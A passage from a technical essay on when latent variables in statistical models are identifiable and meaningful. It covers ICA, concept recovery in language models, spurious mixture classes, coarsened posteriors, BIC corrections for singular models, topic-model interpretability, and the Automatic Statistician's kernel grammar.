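If two models have the same distribution over the data, some transformation usually turns the latent variables of one into those of the other. Squires and Ravikumar show that, for a broad group of models, this transformation must keep both the latent variables' distribution and the way they generate the data within what the model class allows. In factor analysis, rotations meet both conditions, because the rotated factors are still independent and Gaussian and the mixing is still linear. Ruling the rotations out requires either a narrower set of candidate models or data from more than one situation. Narrowing the candidates amounts to giving the excluded models an infinite L(M), so it is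 part of choosing the description language. Data from more situations can lead to different scores for models that score equally on data from one.

Independent component analysis narrows the candidates by requiring non-Gaussian sources. Suppose two independent quantities each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes a diamond, where a large value of one coordinate leaves little room for the other, so the new coordinates are dependent. A model that treats them as independent needs at least 0.44 bits more per observation than one that uses the original coordinates, or 443 bits more for 1,000 observations. Rotating two Gaussian quantities that form a round cloud would add no bits. With non-Gaussian sources, the original coordinates can therefore be distinguished from rotated ones by code length, and the difference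 grows in proportion to the sample size. The closer the sources are to Gaussian, the more observations this takes.

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the observations are an invertible linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian, then the data determine the sources up to their order, sign and scale.

Sparsity can also identify latent variables, even when they outnumber the observed variables. Suppose the data are a linear mixture in which at most s latent variables are non-zero at a time, and every combination of s variables occurs. Each latent variable has a column of weights that gives its effect on the observed variables. If every set of 2s columns is linearly independent, the data determine the latent variables up to order and scale. The condition involves 2s columns because two different explanations of the same data point, each using at most s latent variables,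 would differ in at most 2s of them. That difference would have no effect on the data point, which linear independence rules out. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce this condition, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to them. For nonlinear mixing functions, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves identifiability by assuming that the mixing function itself is sparse.

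Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, apply similar ideas to classification networks. They assume that the log-odds of the labels are linear in the true latent variables and depend on n′ independent combinations of them. If the network's representation has at least n′ dimensions, the part that the classifier uses is a linear function of the latent variables in every optimal solution. With fewer dimensions, the optimal representation is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, linear and nonlinear networks both reached nearly zero excess loss with eight or more dimensions, and the nonlinear networks did better with fewer than eight.

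Linear recovery still leaves the variables mixed together. To get one latent variable per neuron, Zhou and Klindt require exactly as many neurons as latent variables, a particular distribution for those variables, non-negative activity, and a preference for low total activity. This preference acts like a code because it selects among networks that classify equally well.

### Data from several situations

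Auxiliary variables are observed labels such as the date, the country or the segment of a recording. The percentile trick shows why they help. If tall people are relatively heavier in a second country, weight percentiles calculated in the first will rise with height in the second, so height and percentile are no longer independent there. A model that uses such labels assumes that the sources are independent within each situation and combine in the same way in all of them, but that their distributions change enough between situations. The data then determine the sources up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each. In the simplest models reviewed by Hyvärinen and colleagues, only the squares of the sources can be recovered. Time series can replace labels if each source depends strongly enough on its own past and is non-Gaussian enough.

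In an intervention, an experimenter changes the mechanism behind one latent variable and records new data. According to the summary of earlier results in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), interventions on every latent variable can identify the variables and their causal relations under weak further assumptions, even when the variables influence one another. This requirement is hard to meet for images or text, which may depend on thousands of latent variables that nobody knows how to change separately.

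Rajendran and colleagues replace interventions with filtering. Their method uses a set of ordinary images and several filtered sets, such as one containing mostly red objects and another containing mostly large ones. A concept is a direction in an unknown latent space, and its value for an image is the position along that direction. The function from latent variables to images can be any smooth function that never maps two points to the same image. The filtering can be imprecise, with Gaussian errors. To identify n concepts, the method needs the unfiltered set and at least n + 1 filtered ones, which must vary enough in the concepts and values they select. For any two concepts, some set must select for one without the other, because nobody could separate "red" from "large" if the two always occurred together. The data then determine the concepts' values, except for the order of the concepts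 and the scale and constant shift of each one's values. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 latent variables, the method would need 7 data sets and leave the other 995 dimensions undetermined, whereas interventions would require at least 1,000 data sets.

In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) drop the assumption that concepts are directions. They compare labelled classes, such as sharks and turtles, each associated with some of the concepts. The concepts must be independent given the class, and the fitted model may not use more links between classes and concepts than the true process does. Comparing two classes then separates the concepts found only in one of them from the rest. Separating every concept that varies by class requires, for each such concept, a group of classes in which exactly one class has it and the remaining classes together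 include every other concept. The data then determine the concepts up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each. If sharks are the only predators and the only animals with sleek bodies, "predator" and "sleek body" may remain mixed.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, provide a common framework for many of these results. An observed attribute a, such as a country or an intervention, changes the distribution of the latent concepts c, and the concepts generate the data. Their main example is

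P(c | a) ∝ q(c) exp(f(a) · c)

Here q is a baseline distribution, and f(a) is a list of numbers showing how the attribute shifts each concept. Comparing two attribute values cancels the baseline and leaves f(a) − f(a₀). If these differences span all k dimensions of the concept space, which takes at least k + 1 attribute values, the data determine the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a shift. If they span fewer dimensions, this holds only for the part of the concepts that lies in those dimensions. Even when the differences span all k dimensions, the axes remain undetermined, as in factor analysis. *DSReg* (2026) likewise treats linear identifiability as weaker than recovering individual variables.

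Models with equal scores can also make different predictions. Yi and colleagues point out that, if f can be any function, two models may make the same predictions for every attribute value in the data but different ones for a new value. An assumption that links new values to old ones can prevent this, for example that the effects of separate interventions are additive.

### Concepts in text

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete latent concepts generate both the context and the next token. They prove that, if the text almost completely determines the concepts, an ideal model's final representation f(x) of a context x is approximately

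f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b

where ℓ(x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values given the context, and A and b are constants. The proof also requires the concept probabilities to vary between tokens in about as many independent ways as there are combinations. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, so the theorem would need a vocabulary and a final layer of about that size, far larger than in current language models.

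A later theorem in *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists each concept's log-probabilities separately, which takes only 40 numbers for 20 such concepts. It requires enough tokens with different output weights to span the final layer, and a context that almost determines the concepts. The concept probabilities must also differ little from token to token, whereas the 2025 theorem depends on their varying in many ways. The result is still a mixture, and many ways of separating it would fit the same representation. The researchers choose among them by favoring explanations in which few concepts are active.

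*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) shows that, for a hierarchy of discrete concepts, the distribution of the text determines each concept up to a relabelling of its values. This holds only if the true model and the alternative models all satisfy a particular structural condition. An alternative that violates the condition could still have the same distribution and the same L(D | M) as the true model.

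### Which assumptions people can check

Failing a check can rule out a set of candidate models. For example, if no linear transformation makes the observations independent, they are not a linear mixture of independent sources. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because a nonlinear process with different latent variables could have produced exactly the same distribution.

| Source of identifiability | What people can check | What they still have to assume |
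|---|---|---|
| Non-Gaussian sources | Whether the recovered components are independent and non-Gaussian | The true mixing was linear |
| Sparsity | How many variables are active, and whether small sets of columns are independent | The true latent variables were sparse |
| Auxiliary variables | Whether the data change between situations | The mixing stayed the same, and the sources were independent in each situation |
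| Interventions | Whether the data changed | Each intervention affected only its target |
| Filtering by concepts | The number of data sets, and whether two labels always occur together | Concepts are directions, and filtering errors are Gaussian |
| Next-token prediction | Whether the output weights span the final layer | The context almost determines the concepts |

Some of the checks are possible only in principle. With 1,000 columns and five active variables, checking every set of ten columns would take about 2.6 × 10²³ tests. Assumptions about the true latent variables are even harder to check, because people usually know these variables only in simulations or in images made for the purpose.

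Rajendran and colleagues used images of this kind to test whether concepts are directions. They used labelled images of simple objects to find a direction for shape in each of two versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. On new images, the values along this direction clustered by shape, and the values from the two networks were approximately linear functions of each other, as the theorem predicts. However, CLIP's training objective does not match the theorem's setting, so the theorem cannot explain this relationship.

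## Whether the best-scoring latent variables are real or make sense to people

Most identifiability theorems assume that the process behind the data is one of the candidate models. This is almost never exactly true of real measurements. For example, skull breadths within a species do not follow a perfect Gaussian curve. A set of candidates is misspecified if none of them matches the process. One of them will still have the best score, but its latent variables may not correspond to anything outside the model.

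### How one skewed population becomes two classes

Suppose a zoologist measures skulls from a single species, and the breadths have a longer tail on the right than on the left. One Gaussian can't fit this asymmetry, and adding a second under the right tail saves, say, 0.01 bits per skull. The second Gaussian also adds three parameters (its share, mean and spread), and the BIC penalty for each is ½ log₂ n bits, where n is the number of skulls.

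| Skulls | Bits saved by the second Gaussian | BIC's charge for it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 13.4 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 16.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 19.9 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 24.9 |

With about 1,600 skulls or more, the two-class model scores better. At 10,000 skulls it is ahead by 80 bits, or odds of about 10^24 to 1. A third Gaussian that saved another 0.001 bits per skull would improve the score once there were about 21,600 skulls. The saving grows in proportion to the number of skulls, n, but the penalty for extra parameters grows only with log n, so any lasting improvement in fit eventually outweighs the penalty. Two Gaussians do predict these skulls better than one, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there are two kinds of animal.

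Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed shape, the posterior probability of any particular number of classes tends to zero as the data grow, so the inferred number of classes grows without limit. The theorem requires a prior that allows every number of classes and gives some probability to mixtures arbitrarily close to the truth. The assumed shape must also meet some regularity conditions, which Gaussians do.

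The proof has two steps. First, with enough data, nearly all the posterior probability falls on mixtures whose distribution is close to the true one. Second, mixtures of at most, say, seven Gaussians cannot come arbitrarily close to a distribution that is not such a mixture. A sequence of such mixtures can only converge to another mixture of at most seven, unless a Gaussian becomes infinitely flat or narrow, and the theorem's conditions rule out reaching the true distribution that way. Seven classes therefore eventually become too few, as does any other fixed number, even while the model's predictions keep improving.

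In simulations, Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to between 50 and 10,000 observations. When the data came from one or two Gaussians, the posterior concentrated on the right number of classes. When they came from one or two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the number of classes kept growing with more observations. It also grew when 99% of the data came from two Gaussians and only 1% from a Laplace distribution.

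The same thing happened with gene activity measurements from 3,008 mouse brain cells. A sample of 100 cells gave the number of cell types that biologists recognise, but larger samples gave higher and higher numbers. At each sample size the posterior seemed to leave little uncertainty about the number, so a biologist with only one data set would have had no warning that it depended on sample size. Setting an upper limit on the number of classes doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the limit. Cai and colleagues allow that the number may still be useful at a fixed sample size if people account for its dependence on that size.

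### Groups of people that may not exist

Psychologists often use mixture models to divide people into types. A growth model describes each person's repeated measurements, such as a pupil's mathematics scores over several years, by a starting level and a rate of change. A growth mixture model adds latent classes of people with different typical trajectories.

In 2003, Bauer and Curran published an experiment with artificial non-Gaussian data from a single class. They used samples of 200 and 600 people and two degrees of departure from the Gaussian shape. Skewness, which measures asymmetry, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, are both zero for a Gaussian. Both were 1 in the milder case, and they were 1.5 and 6 respectively in the stronger case. The usual fit statistics, including BIC, could make two classes look better than one, and a researcher could not tell from them whether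 the second class was a group of people or a correction for the skewed shape.

In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén replied that researchers should also check whether the best-scoring model fits the data. The two-class model reproduced the means and covariances of Bauer and Curran's data but had far too little skewness and kurtosis. He and Asparouhov therefore simulated data from the fitted model and compared the skewness and kurtosis of the simulated data with those of the real sample. With 600 people, both tests had an estimated power of 1.00 to reject the false two-class model. With 200 people, the skewness test rejected it 67% to 77% of the time and the kurtosis test 8% to 23%.

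This check helps only when the departure from the Gaussian shape is large. With a skewness of 0.1 and a kurtosis of 0.5, 600 people were too few to reject the two false classes. A researcher also can't treat skewed data as a sign of real classes. When Muthén simulated two true classes with average starting levels two standard deviations apart, the skewness at the six measurement times was only 0.06 to 0.27. A researcher who adds classes after a failed check will eventually find a mixture that passes, since enough Gaussians can imitate almost any shape.

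Muthén also questions whether the ambiguity matters. A model with k − 1 continuous factors and no classes can perfectly match the covariances produced by k classes, and he regards the two models as complementary views of the same reality. This is reasonable if the aim is to summarise the data, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether there are two kinds of depression.

*Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) argues that most applications of these models are unlikely to recover the real groups in a population, and that in many cases there are probably no groups, only a continuum that the classes divide. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* traces part of the problem to researchers applying the same fit statistics whether they want to find subgroups or approximate an oddly shaped distribution.

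Evidence from outside the model can help show whether a latent class is real. Muthén reports that in a trial of a depression treatment, membership in a class that improved quickly was associated with changes in brain function early in treatment. But he notes that some evidence of this kind is weaker than it looks. For example, if a steeper trajectory makes alcohol dependence steadily more likely, any division of people into "steep" and "shallow" will predict dependence, even if the dividing line is arbitrary.

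### Asking only for an approximate fit

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose changing what the model has to explain. Standard Bayesian inference conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. Their "coarsened" posterior conditions on it having produced data close to those observed, where a number α sets how close. For one measure of closeness, relative entropy, this amounts approximately to raising the likelihood to a power:

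posterior ∝ prior × ∏_i P(x_i | θ)^ζ, where ζ = 1 / (1 + n/α)

In terms of code length, the bits for the data are multiplied by ζ, so n observations count as nα/(n + α), which never exceeds α. If α is 1,000 in the example of the skewed skulls, the second Gaussian saves at most 10 bits on the data, but the bits needed to describe it approach 15 as the sample grows. One class therefore gives the shorter total code however many skulls the zoologist measures.

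Miller and Dunson illustrate the idea with a fair coin whose results are slightly corrupted, so that 51% of the recorded tosses are heads. With a uniform prior on the bias, the ordinary evidence starts to favour an unfair coin at about 24,000 tosses, and at 100,000 the odds against the fair coin are about two million to one. To tolerate errors of about 0.02 in the proportion of heads, they set α to 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. Their formula gives the fair coin a probability of about 96%, even with unlimited data. If 56% of the tosses are heads, well outside the tolerance, it gives odds of about 290 to 1 against the fair coin.

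They also tested mixtures of up to ten Gaussians on data from two skewed groups of equal size. As the sample grew from 20 to 10,000, the standard posterior used more and more classes, which hid the two groups. With α = 100, the coarsened posterior strongly supported two classes however large the sample. It fit the data visibly worse, but its classes corresponded to the groups.

One drawback is that someone has to choose α, and the choice can determine the number of classes. In the skull example, any α above about 1,600 would eventually bring back the second class. Miller and Dunson applied the method to the velocities of 4,215 galaxies in a large cluster. Values of α between 100 and 500 gave roughly the three or four groups visible in a plot, larger values gave more, and the standard posterior broke these groups into many small ones. They present this as a way to explore data at several levels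 of detail, and say it would be desirable to infer α from the data.

Weakening the likelihood also loses precision when the model is right. With n = α = 100, the sample counts as only 50 observations, and the posterior never becomes certain. If the coin really had a bias of 0.51, no number of tosses would reveal it. Computation is also harder. The usual way of fitting mixtures assigns each observation to a class and updates the classes one at a time, and Miller and Dunson could not make this work with the weakened likelihood. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) nevertheless reports an easy implementation of that general kind, for data on very large numbers of blood cells. It also notes that the measure of closeness determines which departures from the model the method tolerates.

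A different remedy is to let each class have a more flexible shape. *From here to infinity* describes a model in which every class is itself a mixture of 15 Gaussians. The model was allowed up to 30 classes for a dataset of 7,932 cells, with three measurements on each, that people had sorted by hand into four groups. It found four classes and misplaced 3% of the cells, compared with 5.6% for an earlier method. But a mixture of mixtures of Gaussians is itself a larger mixture of Gaussians, and grouping the Gaussians differently would leave the distribution unchanged. The likelihood is therefore the same for every grouping, so the prior has to determine which Gaussians belong together. Cai and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out what happens to the number of classes in such models as the data grow.

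### Why BIC's penalty is wrong for latent variables

BIC's penalty assumes that a large sample confines each parameter to a small interval around one best value. Even when one of the candidates is true, this assumption can fail for latent variable models, because very different parameter values can all be best. Statisticians call such models singular.

A mixture with two unknowns shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a fraction a of the skulls belongs to a second class, whose average breadth is b standard deviations above that of the first, and a and b each have a uniform prior from 0 to 1. If there is really only one class, every pair with a = 0 fits perfectly because the second class is empty, and so does every pair with b = 0 because the classes are identical.

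With 10,000 skulls, we can detect a shift in the overall average of about 0.01 standard deviations. The shift is a × b, so the data rule out only pairs whose product is larger than about 0.01. The remaining pairs fill 5.6% of the square of possible values, so averaging over the square adds a penalty of about 4.2 bits. BIC assumes that the data fix both a and b to within about 0.01, which would leave one ten-thousandth of the square and give a penalty of 13.3 bits. BIC's penalty for the unnecessary class is therefore about 9 bits too large.

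Sumio Watanabe derived the general formula in 2009. As given in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019), but converted to bits, it is

−log₂ P(D | M) ≈ −log₂ P(D | θ₀, M) + λ log₂ n − (m − 1) log₂ ln n

Here θ₀ is the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one. The numbers λ and m describe how quickly the region of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the sample grows. For a regular model with k parameters, λ is k/2 and m is 1, which gives BIC's penalty. For the mixture with one true class, λ is ½ and m is 2.

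If the second class is real and distinct, however, λ in the same model is 1. The right penalty thus depends on the number of true classes, which the score was supposed to determine. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, call this a paradox of circular reasoning. For each smaller model, their criterion, sBIC, calculates the penalty that would apply if that model were true. It then averages the results, giving more weight to the smaller models that score well themselves.

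The method requires λ and m for every combination of model and possible truth. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, object that this limits the number of problems the method can handle. They also question whether a formula that is at best an approximation to the evidence justifies so much work. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, says that mathematicians know λ for only a few models, so he proposes estimating it from simulations.

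Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, can be computed without knowing λ. It raises the likelihood to the power 1/ln n, which is about 0.11 for 10,000 observations, and averages the log-likelihood over the resulting posterior. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) proves that this average has the same leading terms as the log of the evidence, even when the model is singular and misspecified.

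These corrections make the score a better approximation to the evidence, which removes a bias against real latent variables. They don't prevent the extra classes that misspecification produces, because their penalties still grow only with log n. Cai and colleagues sampled from the posterior instead of using BIC, and the number of classes still kept growing.

### Asking readers about topics

A latent variable may help a reader even if it does not correspond to a separate kind of thing in the world. Topic models, which many people use to sort and browse large collections of text, are a good test of this. A topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document mixes several topics in its own proportions. The probability of a word in a document is therefore a weighted sum over topics, like the sum over classes for the skulls.

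Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, asked people to judge the topics of three such models. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the proportions of topics in a document as nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) lets them vary together, so a document about genetics can be more likely to also discuss medicine. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's proportions as free parameters. The researchers fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. They held out 20% of the articles and measured how well the models predicted the words in them.

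| Articles and topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 | 10.56 | 10.58 | 10.59 |
| *New York Times*, 100 | 10.50 | 10.48 | 10.51 |
| *New York Times*, 150 | 10.46 | 10.45 | 10.44 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | 10.86 | 10.87 | 10.87 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | 10.77 | 10.73 | 10.78 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | 10.71 | 10.66 | 10.73 |

The table shows their results converted to bits per word, where lower is better. Models with more topics always scored better. CTM had the shortest code in three of the six rows. In five, it did best on a second measure, the average rank a model gives to the words that actually occur. These scores are not the Bayesian evidence, because they leave out the bits needed to learn the topics from the other 80% of the articles. But like the evidence, they depend only on the probability a model gives to text.

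In the word intrusion task, people saw six words in random order: the five most probable words of one topic and an intruder. The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. If the five words belong together, the intruder should be easy to find, as "apple" is among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. For an LDA topic containing "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven out of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, even though it was one of the topic's own words.

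The topic intrusion task tested whether the model had matched topics to documents sensibly. People read the title and first few sentences of an article and saw four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three were the article's largest topics according to the model, and the fourth, the intruder, was chosen at random from those with a low share. People had to pick the intruder. A correct choice scores 0, and a wrong one scores lower the larger the share the model gave it. If the intruder has a share of 2% and the reader picks a topic with 20%, the score is the natural logarithm of 0.02/0.20, which is −2.3. The article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, and the one called "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored badly.

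Eight paid workers did each set of tasks. CTM usually predicted best but scored worst on both kinds of task. For each kind of model, word intrusion scores tended to fall as predictions improved. In topic intrusion, LDA and pLSI scored about the same however many topics they had, while CTM scored worse as its predictions improved. Chang and colleagues suggest that models with more topics divide the subject matter too finely for readers.

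The experiment gives good reason not to use prediction as a substitute for asking people, but it's weaker evidence that better prediction causes worse topics. Code lengths differed by only about 0.2 bits per word at most within one set of articles, and each set had only nine fitted models. The word intrusion task may also be unfair to CTM. As Chang and colleagues point out, CTM's topics are correlated, so an intruder can come from a closely related topic and seem to fit. They also caution that readers saw only the beginning of each article, while the models used all of it.

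Asking people is slow, so Chang and colleagues suggest building a program that imitates their judgements. One obvious choice is a coherence measure, which scores a topic by how closely related its most probable words are. In their data, however, the average similarity between pairs of words, calculated from WordNet, a dictionary database that links words by meaning, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the word intrusion scores. The number of meanings the words had was a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of −0.24, as readers tended to do worse on topics with more ambiguous words. A program could also use a language model in place of human readers, as Bills and colleagues did with names for neurons, but the model's judgements would then need to be compared with people's.

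### Sixty-three metal boxes

People can also easily name latent variables that are wrong. *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) invents a case in which the right answer is known. A fictional analyst, Tom Swift, receives 63 solid metal boxes, seven of each of nine metals, and knows no geometry or metallurgy. His staff measure eleven properties of each box. Five are basic (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound), and the other six can be calculated from these (volume, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length and the length of the internal diagonal).

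Swift's analysis finds three factors, which explain 90.7% of the variation. He names them from the measurements that have the highest loadings:

| Name | Measurements, with the size of their loadings |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness 0.94, volume 0.93, surface area 0.86, width 0.74, weight 0.72, edge length 0.70 |
| Intensity | Density 0.96, cost per pound 0.92 |
| Shortness | Length 0.95, diagonal 0.88, cross-sectional area 0.74 |

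Swift has some trouble naming the first factor, but none of the three names is absurd, and a stranger could use them to predict roughly which boxes score high. But the three factors obscure the five quantities that determine everything else. When Swift adds nine more properties, such as hardness and boiling point, he gets five factors, which he calls impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

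The good fit can also mislead him about new boxes. Volume and surface area have a correlation of 0.969 in his sample, so he might conclude that they measure the same thing. But a thin sheet of metal can have the same surface area as a cube and far less volume. Armstrong thought many published studies were no better. He cited an analysis of 72 variables for 69 national cultures whose factors included "enlightened affluence" and "bourgeois philistinism". He advised researchers to write down a theory first, including the number and kind of factors they expect, and then use factor analysis to test it.

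Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, reply that Swift used bad methods. He chose the number of factors by a crude rule, which keeps only factors that explain more variation than a single measurement does. He also required the factors to be uncorrelated, although thick boxes in this collection also tend to be wide and long. Preacher and MacCallum reconstructed the data, used better rules to choose the number of factors, and allowed the factors to correlate. They found four factors, which clearly corresponded to thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost per pound. The first three correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.65.

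This is much closer to the truth, and it shows that Armstrong's example is not an argument against every factor analysis. But density and cost remain a single factor, because too few of the measurements depend on cost to separate them. Preacher and MacCallum also considered five factors, the true number, but rejected them partly because the fifth was weak and did not make the result easier to interpret. Once ease of interpretation has been used to choose the model, it is no longer independent evidence that the factors are real.

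Neither analysis used description length, but the boxes illustrate what a shorter description would require. Factor analysis assumes that every measurement is a weighted sum of the factors, whereas volume is thickness × width × length, and weight is that product multiplied by density. In a language that allows multiplication, five columns of numbers and six short formulas reproduce the whole table apart from measurement error, so the 378 values in the other six columns add almost nothing to the description's length. Other sets of five would work too. For example, volume could be treated as basic and length defined as volume ÷ (thickness × width), but most of the formulas would then be longer. Finding five quantities that determine the rest shortens the description, but which five make it shortest depends on the language used to write the formulas.

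## Hypotheses written in a language of named parts

Which description is shortest depends partly on the language, so a designer can choose a language in which every description is readable. The designer gives each basic part a meaning in advance and allows only combinations that keep those meanings clear. The score then ranks only models that people can already understand.

The Automatic Statistician, a program that analyses time series and writes a report on its findings, is a well-developed example. *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) introduced the language and the search. *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) extended the language and added the written report.

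### A grammar for time series

One of their examples is a record of the sun's brightness for each year from 1610 to 2011. The brightness rises and falls about every 11 years, except during the Maunder minimum, from 1645 to 1715, when it hardly varies.

The program treats brightness as an unknown function of time plus noise, and this function is the latent variable. Its prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of dates are jointly Gaussian. A formula called a kernel gives the covariance of the values at any two dates, x and x′. Two of the basic kernels are

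SE(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

PER(x, x′) = σ² exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p) / ℓ²)

Under SE (squared exponential), values at nearby dates are similar, and the similarity fades over a time of about ℓ, so the function is smooth. Under PER, the function repeats exactly with period p.

The grammar allows any sum or product of kernels. A sum describes the total of two independent functions. A product gives two dates a high covariance only if both kernels do. If PER has a period of 10.8 years and SE has an ℓ of 50 years, their product gives brightness a correlation of 0.98 with its value one cycle earlier, but only 0.10 with its value ten cycles earlier. The function is therefore approximately periodic, with a cycle whose shape slowly changes. Each part has a fixed meaning on its own and another when it multiplies something else:

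| Part | On its own | Multiplying another part |
|---|---|---|
| SE | Smooth function | Its shape changes smoothly |
| PER | Periodic function | A periodic function modulates it |
| LIN | Linear function | Its amplitude varies linearly |
| C | Constant | No change except in size |
| WN | Uncorrelated noise | Turns SE, PER or C into noise |
| Change point | – | It applies only before or after some date |

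### Searching and scoring

The search improves a model one change at a time. It can add a basic kernel to any part of the expression, multiply any part by a basic kernel, or replace one basic kernel with another. At each step it tries all of these changes, fits the parameters of each new model, and continues from the one with the best score. Because it follows only one model, it can miss a better one that requires two changes at once.

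In bits, the score is

−log₂ P(D | M) + (|M|/2) log₂ n

Here P(D | M) is the probability of the data averaged over every function the kernel allows. For Gaussian processes, this probability has an exact formula. The kernel's parameters, such as the period, take their best-fitting values, and the second term is the BIC penalty for these |M| parameters. With 402 data points, each parameter adds 4.3 bits, so a new part with two parameters must save at least 8.7 bits elsewhere. Lloyd and colleagues also tried the search without this penalty and found that it overfitted.

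The 2013 language had no change points. On the brightness data, the search found the cycle but had no short way to express the quiet period. No score could have corrected this, because the right model was not among the candidates. With change points added, the 2014 program found eight terms, and the first four explained 92.3% of the variation:

| Term | What the report says, shortened |
|---|---|
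| C | A constant |
| C × window | A constant, from 1643 until 1716 |
| SE × outside the window | A smooth function, until 1643 and from 1716 |
| SE × PER × outside the window | An approximately periodic function with a period of 10.8 years, until 1643 and from 1716 |

### Turning a kernel into sentences

To write these sentences, the program first multiplies out the kernel into a sum of products. This lets it describe each product separately, because a sum of kernels describes a sum of functions. It then simplifies the products. For example, the product of two SE kernels with ℓ equal to 3 and 4 years is a single SE kernel with ℓ equal to 2.4 years.

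In each product, one kernel becomes the noun and the others modify it. PER is always the noun when present, so SE × PER becomes "an approximately periodic function", and the program fills in the fitted period and dates. It starts with the terms that most improve predictions. Its description of the solar data also included a warning that the terms after the fifth improved predictions by no more than 0.1% and might describe only noise, very short trends or side effects of the method.

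The system translates a kernel into words only after selecting it, and the translation does not use the score. *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (2017) describes the system as two algorithms, one that searches for a kernel and one that puts it into words.

Lloyd and colleagues also changed the basic kernels to make the reports clearer. In the 2013 version, the linear and periodic kernels each contained a hidden constant. Multiplying them gave

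(PER + C) × (LIN + C) = PER × LIN + PER + LIN + C

so what should have been one pattern became four. Removing the constants leaves only the first term. They also removed a kernel that could mix long and short trends in a single component. The old and new languages can express almost the same models, and Lloyd and colleagues report that their predictive accuracy was nearly identical. The reports became easier to read because of the choice of parts, with almost no help from the score.

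The score can even favor models that are harder to read. A product of two sums, each containing two kernels, has four kernels as written but multiplies out to four products that contain eight. BIC bases its penalty on the compact version, while a reader has to understand the long one. Lloyd and colleagues therefore tested a second version of the program that multiplies everything out during the search, so that the penalty covers every term.

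They compared both versions with seven other methods on 13 time series. Each method learned from the first 90% of a series and predicted the rest. The table shows the median error, where 1 would mean matching the best method on that series:

| Method | Median relative error |
|---|---|
| Automatic Statistician, accuracy version | 1.07 |
| Automatic Statistician, readable version | 1.45 |
| Spectral kernels | 1.54 |
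| Trend, cycle and irregular parts | 1.80 |
| Weighted sum of fixed kernels | 1.85 |
| Eureqa, a search for equations | 2.23 |
| Change points | 2.25 |
| One smooth kernel | 2.85 |
| Straight line | 3.19 |

The readable version predicted less accurately than the other version but still had a lower median error than every rival. But none of the rivals was a neural network, and most were restricted versions of the same language.

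A kernel search can produce a clear description that is false. Duvenaud and colleagues generated data from seven known kernels, with 300 points each, and tested whether their search could recover the kernels. With little noise, it found all the relevant structure in all but one case. In one test with as much noise as signal, it chose SE × PER for data whose true kernel had no periodic part. The report-writing program would have described this as an approximately periodic function, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

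### Equations

In symbolic regression, the parts are variables, constants and operations such as addition and the sine, and each candidate is an equation. Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist*, rank equations by description length. In bits, the length is approximately

−log₂ P(m) − log₂ P(D | m, θ̂) + ((k + 1)/2) log₂ n

where m is the equation, k is the number of constants in it, and the extra 1 is for the noise level. The prior on equations has the form

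P(m) ∝ exp(−Σ_o (α_o n_o + β_o n_o²))

where n_o is the number of times that operation o appears. The researchers fitted α and β to 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia, so an operation is cheap if people often use it. The prior also breaks ties. The expressions x·x − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) fit any data equally well, but the first uses two operations and the second three. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, admit that the prior is in a sense arbitrary, but point out that anyone can inspect its assumptions.

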